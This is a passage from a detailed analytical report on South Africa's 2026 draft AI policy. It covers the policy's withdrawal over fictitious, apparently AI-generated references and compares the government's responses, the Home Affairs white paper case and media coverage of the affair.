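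Six of the seven titles mention South Africa, and the seventh, entry 33, mentions Africa. All are broad, with wording such as "challenges and opportunities", "lessons" or "implications". Real articles in the same journals tend to have narrower subjects, such as child labour in small gold mines in Uganda or the skills that public-sector IT departments in South Africa struggle to keep. Six of the seven titles have a subtitle after a colon, but this is a poor clue, since five of the nine titles in the real issue of the *Journal of African Law* do too.

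The entries date from 2021 to 2023, and each cites a different journal. Each has an exact page range, between 11 and 19 pages long, which is normal for an article in these fields. None has a DOI or a link, while nine of the ten other journal articles in the list have one or the other. The exception is entry 42, a 2020 article on AI in information technology that was already in the 2024 framework and has no page numbers.

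Entry 9 has no DOI, which is odd because the introduction to the issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* it cites does have one. A compiler who had a real article from that issue open would probably have seen a DOI to copy. A missing DOI is not suspicious in itself, however, and a false reference can easily have one that belongs to another paper, as Topaz and colleagues found.

Most entries in the list give titles without quotation marks, but eleven use them. These are the seven suspect entries and entries 7, 21, 27 and 52, which cite Human Rights Watch and commentary on South Africa's AI policy. All eleven concern Africa, none has a DOI or a link, and none comes from the 2024 framework. This pattern suggests that someone added the eleven as a group, perhaps from a single document or exchange with a chatbot. It does not show that the other four are false, because press and law-firm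 commentary on the framework certainly existed in 2024, and these entries have no volume or page numbers to check.

The false entries differ most in how closely they resemble real publications. No known journal matches the one in entry 5. Entry 33 has the right journal, volume and year, but other articles occupy the pages it gives. Entries 10 and 22 give page numbers that are impossible for the issues they cite, and entry 19 places a 2021 article in a 2016 volume. Entry 10 comes closest to a real citation because Hersh did publish in the December 2022 issue it cites, so a reader who checked only that name against the contents page would have found it.

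## The department's first answer, that the errors left the policy intact

When News24 asked about the false references, the department called them "technical referencing matters" that "do not affect the substance, integrity or policy direction" of the draft. It pointed to the many revisions since 2024 and to the research, expert input and talks with industry behind them. It also said it needed time to find out where the discrepancies came from.

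The department therefore ruled out any effect on the content before it knew the cause. This was premature, because an official who padded a finished text with sources would have done less harm than one who took both the text and the sources from a chatbot. The reply could still be right, but the evidence for it is better on the draft's substance and direction than on its integrity.

### The case for the department

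Whether South Africa needs an AI ombudsperson depends on what the office would cost, what it could achieve and who would otherwise handle complaints. A false reference does not change any of this, and a real article would not have settled the question either.

Critics judged the proposals in this way before anyone publicly questioned the references. In an article that Polity also carried, Ahmore Burger-Smidt objected that the draft leaves "high-risk" undefined. The objection compares the draft with the European Union's AI Act, so readers can assess it without the reference list. The Act is binding, sorts AI systems into detailed risk classes, and provides for compliance checks, monitoring once systems are on the market, and penalties.

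The text itself has other faults. Section 4.6 proposes an AI Regulatory Authority, while section 4.7, which starts on the same page, calls for an AI Regulatory Council. The description of the National AI Commission contains a sentence about "the Board" that appears word for word in the description of the AI Ethics Board, so somebody seems to have pasted it into the wrong place.

The fullest defence of the content came from Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, which compares how countries govern AI. In *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, written within days of the withdrawal, Adams argued that "much of this draft policy is very good". In Adams's experience, many governments claim to care about ethics but ignore inequality, disability and gender. The draft addresses all three, ties the rules to constitutional rights and gives people harmed by AI a way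 to seek redress. Adams distinguishes a policy's credibility, which depends on accurate evidence, from its legitimacy, which comes from the process and mandate behind it. On this view, the false references damaged the draft's credibility but left its legitimacy largely intact.

Adams took part in the consultations for years, and experts from the same centre helped shape the draft, so Adams is not a neutral judge. But anyone can check the description against the Gazette, and it is broadly accurate. For example, the draft proposes human rights and gender impact assessments.

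The department's point about outside input also has some support. The explanatory note lists the submissions on the 2024 framework as part of the draft's basis and does not mention academic articles. Nobody has challenged any of the 28 submissions in the reference list, and a few may have influenced the text. The University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law sent one, and the draft has detailed provisions on manipulative AI systems and children's data. The Ethics Institute sent another, and the draft names it as a body that could help to develop ethical standards. These matches only suggest influence, because the draft never links a proposal to a submission.

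The claim about the policy's direction is the easiest to defend. The law firm Fasken expected that the direction would not necessarily change much after the department dealt with the citations, because the 2024 framework was still in place. The framework's reference list also contained none of the seven suspect entries, so the department had set the policy's general direction before anyone added them.

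This argument doesn't cover what the department added after 2024. In the foreword, the acting director-general calls the "deeper focus on the ethical governance of AI systems" a key enhancement, and most of the suspect titles concern ethics, law or accountability. Because of this overlap, the department needs to defend the additions separately, even though the overlap does not show that false sources inspired them.

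### What the footnotes cite

Readers can check whether the false entries support anything in the text. The department's draft has 24 footnotes, all between pages 8 and 21.

| Footnotes | Pages | What they support | Entries in the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 8–9 | The definition of AI | 3, 16, 42, 48 |
| 8–14 | 9–10 | The definition of machine learning | 2, 31, 32, 37, 39, 57 |
| 15–22 | 10–11 | The definition of deep learning | 8, 24, 37, 38, 67 |
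| 23 | 15 | The Futures Triangle, a planning method | None |
| 24 | 21 | A quotation on human-centred values | 46 |

None of the footnotes cites any of the seven suspect entries, and the main text does not mention their authors or titles. Schutters (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*, described the hallucinations as "holding up the very policy" they appeared in, but the policy's text did not literally rely on them.

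The genuine sources also support little of the policy. The first 22 footnotes support textbook definitions, and deleting them would not change any of the proposals. Some are odd choices. The source for the definition of machine learning is a study of forecasting electricity use, and the source for a statement about decision-making in healthcare, finance and digital markets is a paper on share prices in Nepal.

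The draft has no footnotes from page 22 until the reference list begins on page 79. Those 57 pages contain the seven new institutions, the six pillars and every detailed intervention. The footnotes in the whole document cite only 15 of the 67 entries in the reference list. The other 52 are the 28 submissions, the seven suspect entries and 17 further works, including a World Bank report on AI in the public sector and an article that argues against opaque models for high-stakes decisions. The text names a few of the 17, though, such as the report of the presidential commission on the fourth industrial revolution.

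Like most of the list, the false entries do not appear in the footnotes, though seven of the ten other journal articles do. One explanation is that somebody added the false entries to the list without using them in the text. But nearly all the footnotes concern definitions, for which an article on AI policy in Africa would have been of little use.

### The doubtful source in footnote 23

A separate problem is that footnote 23 cites an article that is not in the reference list. The footnote supports section 3.4 of the draft, which uses the Futures Triangle and calls it a "crucial framework" for the policy. The triangle sorts the influences on the future into current trends (the "push of the present"), hopes (the "pull of the future") and inherited obstacles (the "weight of the past"). The footnote cites a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah, "The Futures Triangle: Tracing the outline of the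 future", in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, 13(2), pages 1–10. Entry 29 in the reference list is a different article by Inayatullah, from 2023.

The 2023 article is real. In *The Futures Triangle*, Inayatullah (2023) explains how he devised the method at a workshop in 1997 and how he and others developed it. The only 2008 work he cites is "Six Pillars", a *Foresight* article about a larger approach that includes the triangle. It would be strange for him to leave his own ten-page article on the method out of a history of it.

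The article is also missing from *Articles by Sohail Inayatullah* on Metafuture, his and Ivana Milojević's website. That list seems to be incomplete, since it lacks a 2003 article from the *Journal of Futures Studies* that he cites in his history. The volume number in the footnote is plausible, because the next issue, 13(3), dates from February 2009. The footnote probably cites an article that does not exist, although it may garble the title of a real one. The contents page of issue 13(2) should show which is true.

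This footnote tests the department's claim better than the seven suspect entries do, because here a passage does rest on a doubtful source. The passage is still sound, since the method exists and the draft describes its three parts correctly. An editor could repair the footnote by citing entry 29 instead.

The draft does apply the method badly in one respect. Inayatullah treats the push of the present as quantitative and asks users to show a measured increase, for example in trade flows. The draft also describes the push of the present as "quantitative factors" but lists four of them without giving any figures. This is a substantive fault that a correct footnote would not have fixed.

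If the 2008 article does not exist, the problem extended beyond the reference list that News24 had checked and the department was reviewing.

### What the department's defence leaves out

The department was right about the policy's substance in the narrow sense that an editor could delete all seven false entries without removing the stated support for any sentence. If a passage had relied on one of them, readers would have had to find another source for that passage or disregard it.

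Deleting the seven references would not make the original list honest, though. A reference list normally shows the works a text cites or the works its writers consulted. The draft does not cite the seven articles, and the drafters could not have consulted them because they do not exist, so the list misstates their research in either case. The claim of "integrity" was therefore the weakest part of the department's reply. Malatsi soon abandoned the position, telling the public that the failure was "not a mere technical issue", SAnews reported.

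The false references left the proposals untouched largely because the proposals cite almost nothing. The draft calls Singapore's funding and mentorship schemes for start-ups "successful" and takes them as a model, but gives no evidence of their results. It bases the AI Insurance Superfund on the Road Accident Fund without discussing how well that fund has worked. It also cites no source for a projection that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

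Some of this evidence may be in background papers, such as the impact assessment officials carried out before Cabinet saw the draft. But a member of the public with two months to comment would still have struggled to tell which proposals were based on research, which on a submission and which on an official's opinion. The department described the policy as evidence-based, so this seems a more serious weakness than seven bad entries in the reference list, and correcting those entries would not have fixed it.

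### How far doubt should spread

Johan Fourie predicted that readers' doubts would spread to the whole document, but he did not claim that the proposals were wrong. The Next Web went further, claiming that suspicion of the entire bibliography also fell on the analysis behind the proposals. It was reasonable to suspect the bibliography until somebody checked it. Extending that suspicion to the analysis assumes that the drafters based their proposals on the listed sources, and nothing in the footnotes shows that they did.

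Fourie's point is stronger because it concerns trust. Readers can't verify everything in a policy, so they judge the care taken with the rest by the parts they can check. References are among the easiest parts to get right. In September, Malatsi admitted, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", a quote Whitehead (2026) used as a headline. It is unclear from this admission how closely anyone checked the other 78 pages.

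The draft's account of the consultations and its $19.9 trillion figure rest only on the department's word, so readers now have good reason to trust them less. They have much less reason to doubt the case for an ombudsperson, which they can assess for themselves. It would be a mistake to reject that office because Karr and Smith never wrote an article on digital rights.

The errors do bear on the substance of one proposal. Adams, while defending the draft, relays the critics' question of how a government can govern AI when it cannot use AI responsibly itself. Section 4.5 would make the department the custodian of AI policy and have it oversee compliance with AI rules. Its failure to check its own document is evidence about whether it could do that job, though a single failure is weak evidence.

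Others apply a stricter standard. The Citizen reported that Khusela Diko, who chairs the portfolio committee, thought the affair had "seriously called into question" the draft's integrity. Stellenbosch University warns in its guidance that fabricated references undermine the credibility and integrity of written research, and it mentions the withdrawn draft as an example of the risk to reputations. Arguments in research often depend on the works cited, although the draft's did not. The standard still applies to some extent because the department claimed to have followed an evidence-based process.

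The government later moved further from its first answer. In June the Minister in the Presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, said the withdrawal would allow a "rework" so the policy could achieve its goals, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A rework goes beyond correcting the reference list, although Ntshavheni named no proposal that would change. Malatsi wanted the new draft to use the "best available evidence", as Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel* reports. By August, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) was arguing in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the revised version had to win back public trust.

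The new text will allow a fairer test of the department's claim that the errors left the policy intact. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the text is due before Cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that. If the expert panel works from properly checked evidence and keeps most of the original proposals, the department's claim will look much stronger.

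## The minister's decision to withdraw the draft, and the case for correcting it

News24's report appeared on Saturday 25 April 2026. By Sunday evening, about a day after the department claimed the policy was intact, Malatsi had withdrawn the whole document.

### From an investigation to a withdrawal

Malatsi did not withdraw the draft at first, and the public could still comment on it. In a post on X on Saturday, which The Citizen quoted, he wrote that he had asked the department's director-general to investigate and to act against anyone responsible for wrongdoing.

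Others wanted Malatsi to go further. Phumzile van Damme, a DA spokesperson on communications until she left the party in 2021, wrote on Saturday that he must withdraw the policy. Khusela Diko of the ANC, who chairs the portfolio committee, called on him to withdraw the draft, review it properly, and publish it again for comment once he could stand behind it. TechCentral described these as calls from "across the political divide", although a DA colleague in Cabinet publicly defended Malatsi.

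Neither woman asked the government to give up on an AI policy. Some critics wanted a different policy for reasons unrelated to the references. A week earlier, the technology investor Stafford Masie had complained in an open letter that the draft would create an elaborate governance system before the government had committed any money to computing infrastructure.

Malatsi announced the withdrawal on X on Sunday evening, and SAnews carried the news at about eight o'clock.

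### What Malatsi claimed

Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces Malatsi's full statement, which is about 170 words long. He began by confirming that the reference list contained fictitious sources. The department had established this in about a day through "internal questions". He did not say whether officials had checked the rest of the list.

Malatsi then called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility". This reversed the department's first answer on integrity, but he did not mention substance or policy direction, which that answer had also covered. A month later he told MPs that much of the policy's substance "had not been widely contested" before the exposé. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that he had come to think the proposals were wrong.

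Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" for the fabricated references was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Moonstone rightly read this as a likely cause and not a finding. Malatsi's explanation covers only the citations, so it leaves open whether officials used AI to write any of the text. The opposition MK Party accused him of blaming the tool instead of the people who used it, according to Daily News (2026). That criticism is only partly fair, because he mentioned the missing checks in the same sentence, and people were responsible for those checks.

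The minister promised that those responsible for drafting and quality assurance would face "consequence management", the government's term for discipline. He also argued that the lapse proved the need for "vigilant human oversight" of AI.

Moonstone pointed out that Malatsi gave no date for a new draft and did not say whether the consultation would start again. He also did not say what would happen to the comments people had already sent. He did not mention Cabinet, although it had approved the draft for publication a month earlier.

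### The formal withdrawal

A post on X does not cancel a notice in the Government Gazette. The formal steps took until June, as these dates show.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 April | The department publishes the draft as notice 3880, with comments due by 10 June |
| 26 April | Malatsi announces the withdrawal on X |
| 4 June | Malatsi signs the notice of withdrawal |
| 5 June | The Minister in the Presidency announces that Cabinet has approved the withdrawal |
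| 10 June | The original deadline for comments passes |
| 12 June | The notice of withdrawal appears in the Gazette as notice 3978 |

Malatsi signed the notice the day before the announcement about Cabinet, but he may already have had its approval, because the announcement came at a briefing held after Cabinet had met. SAnews wrongly reported that the draft appeared in March, which is when Cabinet first approved it.

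The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) consists of two sentences. The second withdraws the draft "in its entirety effective from the date of publication". This most naturally means that the withdrawal took effect when the notice appeared, on 12 June, though "publication" read in isolation could also refer to the draft's appearance in April.

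Malatsi had disowned the draft, but the notice inviting comments on it still stood for the 47 days between his announcement and the formal withdrawal. The deadline for comments passed two days before the withdrawal, so the public formally had its full two months. It is unclear whether officials would have considered a comment that arrived in May, and few people had any reason to send one.

The withdrawal had little legal effect, because the draft had never bound anyone. Fasken told its clients that existing statutes, including the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, still applied to AI tools. It advised companies to set their own AI rules without waiting for a new draft.

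### The case for withdrawal

The simplest argument for withdrawal concerns trust, since the department had failed in the document that set out how others should use AI. Malatsi acknowledged the irony on SABC News on Monday morning, saying that the policy was to come with guidelines on responsible use of AI and that "we fell short of that". Naomi Thompson, founder of the Legal Innovation Summit, called the withdrawal "the right call" and an example of accountability in Africa Legal's *A massive embarrassment* (2026). A quiet correction in the Gazette would have looked like a continuation of the department's first answer.

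Withdrawal also spared people the effort of commenting on a text that might soon change. On 26 April the public still had 45 days to comment, and a serious submission on an 86-page policy can take an organisation weeks to write.

In Daily Maverick (2026), Schutters made the stronger claim that the department wanted to stop further comment on a "structurally compromised document". Schutters wrote that the errors affected three of the six pillars, or more than a third of the policy. The main example is a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, which the draft supposedly cited to justify its treatment of high-risk AI. However, none of the seven suspect entries in the published document names that author or journal, and the pages that set out the pillars have no footnotes. The example looks like a mistake, and without it the claim about the three pillars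 has little support.

A better argument for withdrawal is that the department knew little about how the draft had been produced. On 26 April it could offer only a "plausible explanation" of how the false references had got into the list, and it had not told the public whether AI had also produced parts of the text. If it had corrected only the reference list, it would have vouched for a document whose origins it was still investigating.

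Correcting only the five references that News24 printed would have left entries 19 and 22 in the list, as well as the doubtful article in footnote 23. If a reader had found one of these a week later, Malatsi would probably have had to withdraw the draft anyway, and would have received less credit for doing so.

### The case for correction

Lucien Pierce, who heads the technology practice at the law firm Phukubje Pierce Masithela, warned on LinkedIn against "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". The hallucinated references disappointed him, but he considered the policy well thought through and suited to South Africa's circumstances. He feared the public might wait six to twelve months for the next version, and longer for legislation.

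Africa Legal does not report that Pierce asked Malatsi to reverse the decision, and Pierce seems to have accepted that the department would now revise the draft. He proposed that the regulators of financial services, communications, data protection and competition issue directives and guidelines in the meantime. He supported the draft's content and warned about delay, but his reported remarks do not include a plan for correcting the draft.

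Correcting the draft would not have been complicated. The department could have checked the whole reference list, published a notice deleting the false entries, explained how it had done the checks, and given the public more time, all without changing the policy's text.

The draft was at the consultation stage, which also favoured correcting it, because governments consult the public partly so that outsiders can find faults. Malatsi came close to making this argument in May, when he told MPs that the department had issued the draft as a foundation for outside contributions.

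But a new reference list would not have answered the question about the text. The department could have dealt with both problems by suspending the consultation for a few weeks, completing its inquiry and then republishing the same text or a revised one. Diko's sequence of withdrawal, review and re-release would have allowed this too. Withdrawal did not itself require a long delay. Most of the delay comes from the government's later decision to reopen the policy's content.

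People who found the draft weak on other grounds welcomed that decision. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) called the withdrawal an opportunity rather than a setback. Its committee on AI had already asked for clearer concepts, more coherent analysis and better use of evidence. For the next version, it wanted officials to disclose any use of AI, document their methods and sources, and submit AI-informed work to independent experts. Correcting the reference list would have met almost none of these requests.

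Others saw the withdrawal as a chance to add subjects to the policy. The University of Johannesburg article *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* asks how the South African Qualifications Authority should vet foreign degrees that students may have earned with the help of AI, a question the withdrawn draft did not cover. But critics could have raised such omissions before 10 June anyway, so they are a weak reason for preferring withdrawal.

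On balance, Malatsi's decision was reasonable given what he knew that Sunday. The case for correction is stronger if the fault was confined to the references, but he could not yet assume that it was.

### The Home Affairs white paper

Four days after Malatsi's statement, the Department of Home Affairs faced a similar decision about its Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection, and chose to correct it rather than withdraw it. A white paper sets out policy that the government has settled on, often before it drafts a law. This one proposes to merge the country's citizenship, immigration and refugee statutes into a single act. Cabinet had approved it "for implementation", according to UCT Libraries' *Cabinet approved the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection* (2026). Cabinet had approved the AI draft only for public comment.

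News24 also found hallucinations in 102 of the white paper's 148 references, as Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026) reports. Bettencourt's *Home affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research* gives the same figure and calls all 102 "completely fake", which is probably too strong. According to the summary in Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026), some references led nowhere, but others gave the titles of existing works with the wrong authors and dates, and several mixed two sources together. The 102 are therefore best understood as references that failed News24's check.

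Even so, the white paper's list was in far worse condition than the AI draft's.

| | Draft AI policy | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Open for public comment | Ready for implementation |
| References that failed News24's check | At least 6 of 67 (9%) | 102 of 148 (69%) |
| Withdrawn | The whole document | The reference list |
| Kept | Nothing, though the 2024 framework remained | The body of the white paper |

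The Department of Home Affairs explains in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* why it kept the text of its white paper. An initial review suggested that somebody had generated the references and attached them afterwards, since the body of the paper does not cite them. The department added that the policy came from work across departments and public consultation, so the hallucinations did not "materially" affect it. It withdrew the reference list until an independent investigation could establish how the false references got there.

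Malatsi could have made nearly the same argument, because the text of the draft AI policy did not rely on its false references either, and its proposals also came from a long consultation.

The argument also has the same weakness in both cases. Home Affairs declared the text sound based on a first look, before its investigators had reported. If the drafters did not use the listed works, readers still need to know what evidence they did use, and removing the list took away false information without telling them.

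Party loyalty does not explain the different decisions, since Home Affairs Minister Leon Schreiber also belongs to the DA. The stage each document had reached may explain more. Withdrawing the white paper would have undone a settled policy and delayed a major legal reform, whereas withdrawing the AI draft mainly delayed the policy. But the stage is a poor guide to which document needed the stricter remedy, because readers can still point out errors in a draft before the government adopts it, and a white paper ready for implementation no longer has that safeguard. The subject probably mattered too, because false citations generated by AI are more embarrassing in an AI policy than in an immigration policy. Home Affairs gave neither the stage nor the subject as a reason for its decision.

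Home Affairs went further than Malatsi had in his statement by appointing a law firm to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. TechCentral thought the two cases raised questions about how widely the practice had spread in government, which such a review could help to answer. Home Affairs also suspended two officials and promised to build AI checks and declarations into its approval process. In MyBroadband's *Home Affairs suspends senior officials over policy which used fake AI research* (2026), Schreiber said that all departments under DA ministers would have to adopt AI verification, and that he would ask Cabinet to extend it to the whole government.

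### The expert panel

Malatsi appointed an expert panel in May to review the withdrawn draft, and his department presented its plans to the portfolio committee on 26 May. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. The other six members include a professor of data science, a cybersecurity researcher, a member of the National Planning Commission and two lawyers (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*).

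The panel gives its recommendations to the minister, and a team inside the department then redrafts the policy. Malatsi told MPs that the department should keep a prominent role in finishing it. The department that produced the first draft therefore also writes the new one, but the panel must give an opinion on whether the new text accurately reflects its advice and whether any serious concerns remain.

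The panel assesses whether the draft's policy positions are sound and backed by adequate evidence, and it identifies sections to revise, expand or remove. This is a much wider review than a correction notice for the bibliography would have involved.

The panel must also recommend verified sources to "replace fictitious citations". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because the fictitious works supported nothing in the text. It could also encourage people to look for articles that agree with a decision already made. The rest of the instruction, to strengthen the evidence behind the main policy positions, is more useful, because the first draft mostly left them without sources.

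The department's plan also includes new internal controls on AI, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The director-general told MPs that the department was already enforcing an internal policy on the use of AI.

### A timetable that slipped

In May the department aimed to send the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. Malatsi wanted a final policy by the end of the financial year, on 31 March 2027, to avoid a long "policy vacuum". That timetable was optimistic. If the public again had two months to comment, the consultation would end in March, leaving officials at most a few weeks to read the comments, revise the text and take it back to Cabinet.

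By September Malatsi was promising only to put a new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Schutters's (2026) report from the GovTech conference. That had previously been the deadline for finishing the policy. In late October van Rooyen reported that the team was working towards a deadline of 30 November. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, added that the government would keep the text private until Cabinet approved it for comment.

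The upper end of Pierce's estimate of six to twelve months now looks about right, or perhaps slightly too short. The first draft appeared in the Gazette 16 days after Cabinet approved it. If Cabinet approves the second at the end of March 2027 and publication takes as long, the public will see it in mid-April, about a year after the first. Any delay in Cabinet would push publication past Pierce's range.

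The withdrawal caused only part of this delay. The department had missed its original target before anyone questioned the references, and even a corrected draft would have needed months of revision after the comments came in. But the public could have read and criticised a text throughout that time.

Parliament has also struggled to follow the work. Officials briefed MPs on the first draft in February, before its publication. But in November the officials rewriting the draft told the portfolio committee they had no mandate to brief its members, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) also mentions that the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act.

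The day after the team's deadline, the opinion article *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026) still treated the new policy as a future opportunity. The redraft has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team finished on time, how many of the original proposals it kept, or what evidence it now cites for them.

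## How Reuters and other outlets reported the affair

On the day News24 published its report, Phumzile van Damme warned that the affair could become a global story about the pitfalls of AI, according to TechCentral. Two days later, on Monday 27 April, Reuters covered the withdrawal, and outlets as far away as Malaysia and the United States carried its text. Most journalists correctly reported the main point, that the draft cited articles nobody had published. Many got details wrong, and some of these mistakes spread from one outlet to another.

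### The South African reports

News24 seems to have run its article under two headlines. The copy in the AI Incident Database has the more cautious one, in which experts "believe" the references are hallucinations. An item from the South African Medical Association's journals, on the call for comments and the draft's withdrawal, cites the article as "Govt used fake, made-up research for SA's AI policy". The reporters could not support this stronger claim. They had found false entries in the reference list but had not shown that officials used these works to write the policy, and the draft's text never cites them.

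Other newsrooms made the stronger claim that the drafters had used made-up research. The Citizen put "fake, made-up research" in its headline. At ITWeb, Mzekandaba (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws SA's draft national AI policy*, wrote of made-up research "used to draft" the framework.

Mzekandaba's ITWeb report also misquotes News24, which had written that some of the "academic journal articles" in the list were "completely fictitious". ITWeb left out the word "articles" and wrote that several of the academic journals were fictitious, when only one journal was untraceable. It repeated the mistake in June, when it reported the formal withdrawal.

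TechCentral's first report, published on Sunday before Malatsi withdrew the draft, was among the most accurate. Duncan McLeod credited News24, reported that at least six of the 67 references were false, and explained that the list included invented journals as well as real journals that had never published the cited work. But he wrongly wrote that the editors of three journals had "independently confirmed" that the articles never appeared. Karamjit Gill of *AI & Society* had said only that he could not find the one attributed to his journal. The Next Web later repeated the mistake, also using the phrase "independently confirmed".

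Before the withdrawal, the technology site Tech Labari wrote in *South Africa's Draft AI Policy Allegedly Contains AI Hallucinations* (2026) that authors "credited with foundational research" had never written on the topics in question. TechCentral's report on the withdrawal attributes this finding to News24, in nearly the same words, and The Next Web has a version of it as well. News24's article contains no such finding. Its reporters did not describe checking any author's publications, and the closest they came was quoting a journal editor who said that nobody called Burman had ever published there. The phrase "foundational research" also fits poorly with article titles like "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa".

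According to the author box under its story, Tech Labari uses this byline for stories "published using AI", so a language model may have added the claim. TechCentral and The Next Web could have copied it from Tech Labari, or all three could have taken it from another source, such as an earlier version of News24's text.

After Malatsi issued his statement, South African outlets relied on it heavily and credited News24 less often. The minister had referred to "revelations" without saying who made them, and neither SAnews nor the Mail & Guardian's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fake citations* (2026) named the source. Nozulela's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026), in the Independent on Saturday, credited only "media reports".

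The Mail & Guardian did look at the draft itself, and quoted the acting director-general's foreword. But it reworded two of Malatsi's sentences inside quotation marks. For example, he wrote that the lapse "proves why" human oversight is critical, but the newspaper quoted him as writing that it "underscores why". The change hardly affects the meaning.

### What Reuters reported

*South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (Peyton, 2026) is a Reuters report of about 200 words from Johannesburg. It opens with the withdrawal and attributes it to fictitious sources "which appeared to have been AI-generated".

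Nearly everything in the report about the false references came from Malatsi's post on X. Peyton quoted Malatsi's "most plausible explanation", his admission that the failure was "not a mere technical issue", and his remarks about human oversight and humility. The rest of the report described the draft's proposals, including three of the seven new institutions and the tax breaks and grants for companies. Peyton added that Malatsi had promised consequences for those responsible and had given no date for a new draft.

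Peyton described the use of AI carefully, applying the phrase "appeared to have been" only to the references and not suggesting that AI wrote the policy. The headline was less careful, with "fake AI-generated sources" and no "appeared". Headlines have little room for such qualifiers, but many people read only the headline.

Peyton's report does not mention News24, the number of false references, or the journals and their editors. It also omits the department's first claim that the errors did not matter, and the public calls for Malatsi to withdraw the draft. The government had defended the document only a day before withdrawing it under pressure, but without this background the withdrawal looks like a prompt correction.

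Reuters filled some of these gaps a month later, when Malatsi briefed MPs. *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026), published on 26 May, reported his admission that internal checks had missed the problem before News24 exposed it. The wording, "fictitious and potentially AI-generated", was more cautious than in April. This is a little surprising, because in the same report Malatsi acknowledged a lack of disclosure about the use of AI in compiling the references.

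The follow-up also covered the expert panel, the suspension of two officials and the plan to publish a new draft in January 2027, but it still did not give the number of false references. Whitehead reported that the publication date has since slipped.

### How the credit to News24 got lost

News outlets often reprint agency reports with few changes. The Star in Malaysia ran the April report in full. TRT Afrika, part of Turkey's state broadcaster, added one subheading to the Reuters text, and Peyton's report also appeared on the website of WEVE, an American radio station. On 28 April, the South African news site Polity published the Reuters text, which did not name the South African newsroom that had exposed the fabricated references.

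Some later reports credited the wrong people. The digital-policy project CADE, in *South Africa withdraws AI policy*, wrote that Reuters had reported the development first and that officials had found the false sources. Semafor similarly wrote in *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) that South Africa withdrew the draft "after discovering" the hallucinations. African Business' *South Africa's AI policy withdrawn after AI-generated citations found* does not name News24 either, though it goes beyond the minister's statement by quoting his interview with the broadcaster SABC.

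Researchers who start with the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1467* will find News24's original article because it is listed before the Reuters report. Only the original includes the editors' replies, which are the best published evidence that the references are false.

### The accounts compared with the evidence

The table compares six reports with News24's article. Two of the six come from outlets that cover technology in several countries: WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa's AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026) and an article by Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West.

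| Report | False references | What the 67 were | Were the journals real? | What AI produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News24 | At least six | A mixture that included submissions | One untraceable, others real | The references, most likely |
| TechCentral, first report | At least six | A reference list | Some were not | The references, almost certainly |
| Mzekandaba, ITWeb | No number | Not mentioned | Several were not | The references, quoting Malatsi |
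| Peyton, Reuters | No number | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The references, apparently |
| WeeTracker | At least six | A reference list | Names only real ones | The references |
| The Next Web | At least six | "Academic citations" | Yes | The policy, in the headline |
| Rest of World | At least six | Sources in a bibliography | Several were not | The references |

The outlets that gave a number all gave the same one, but their agreement does not confirm it. Rest of World took the figure from Article One's letter to the minister, and the others relied on News24. None of them reported checking the list themselves, although the Gazette was free to read online.

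The Next Web wrongly described the draft's references as "67 academic citations". The list in the Government Gazette, which takes a few minutes to check, shows that 28 of the 67 are submissions. Counting them as academic citations makes the draft look better researched than it was and the false references look rarer. The Ukrainian news agency UNN repeated the phrase in *South Africa withdrew its AI policy*, which cites The Independent.

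News24 had found no trace of one cited journal, the *AI Policy Journal*, which was the first example in its article. ITWeb wrongly reported that several journals were missing, and Rest of World repeated this as a quotation from News24. The Next Web made the opposite mistake, claiming that "The journals were real".

The Next Web concluded from this error that the false references looked so plausible that only checking whether each one existed could have exposed them. That is true of most of them, but the drafters missed at least one easy warning, since anyone who searched for the *AI Policy Journal* by name would have had good reason for suspicion without looking up a single article.

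The Next Web also made smaller errors, dating the withdrawal to 27 April instead of 26 April and giving the draft five pillars instead of six. Rest of World counted 17 days between publication and withdrawal, which also assumes the later date. Both outlets may have used the date of the Reuters report, though Peyton correctly wrote that Malatsi had posted his statement on Sunday.

WeeTracker credited News24 and did well on the points in the table but got the order of events wrong. It reported that Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March "after a special sitting on 1 April", and that Khusela Diko had demanded a withdrawal "days earlier", although News24's report was only a day old.

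### Headlines claiming that AI wrote the policy

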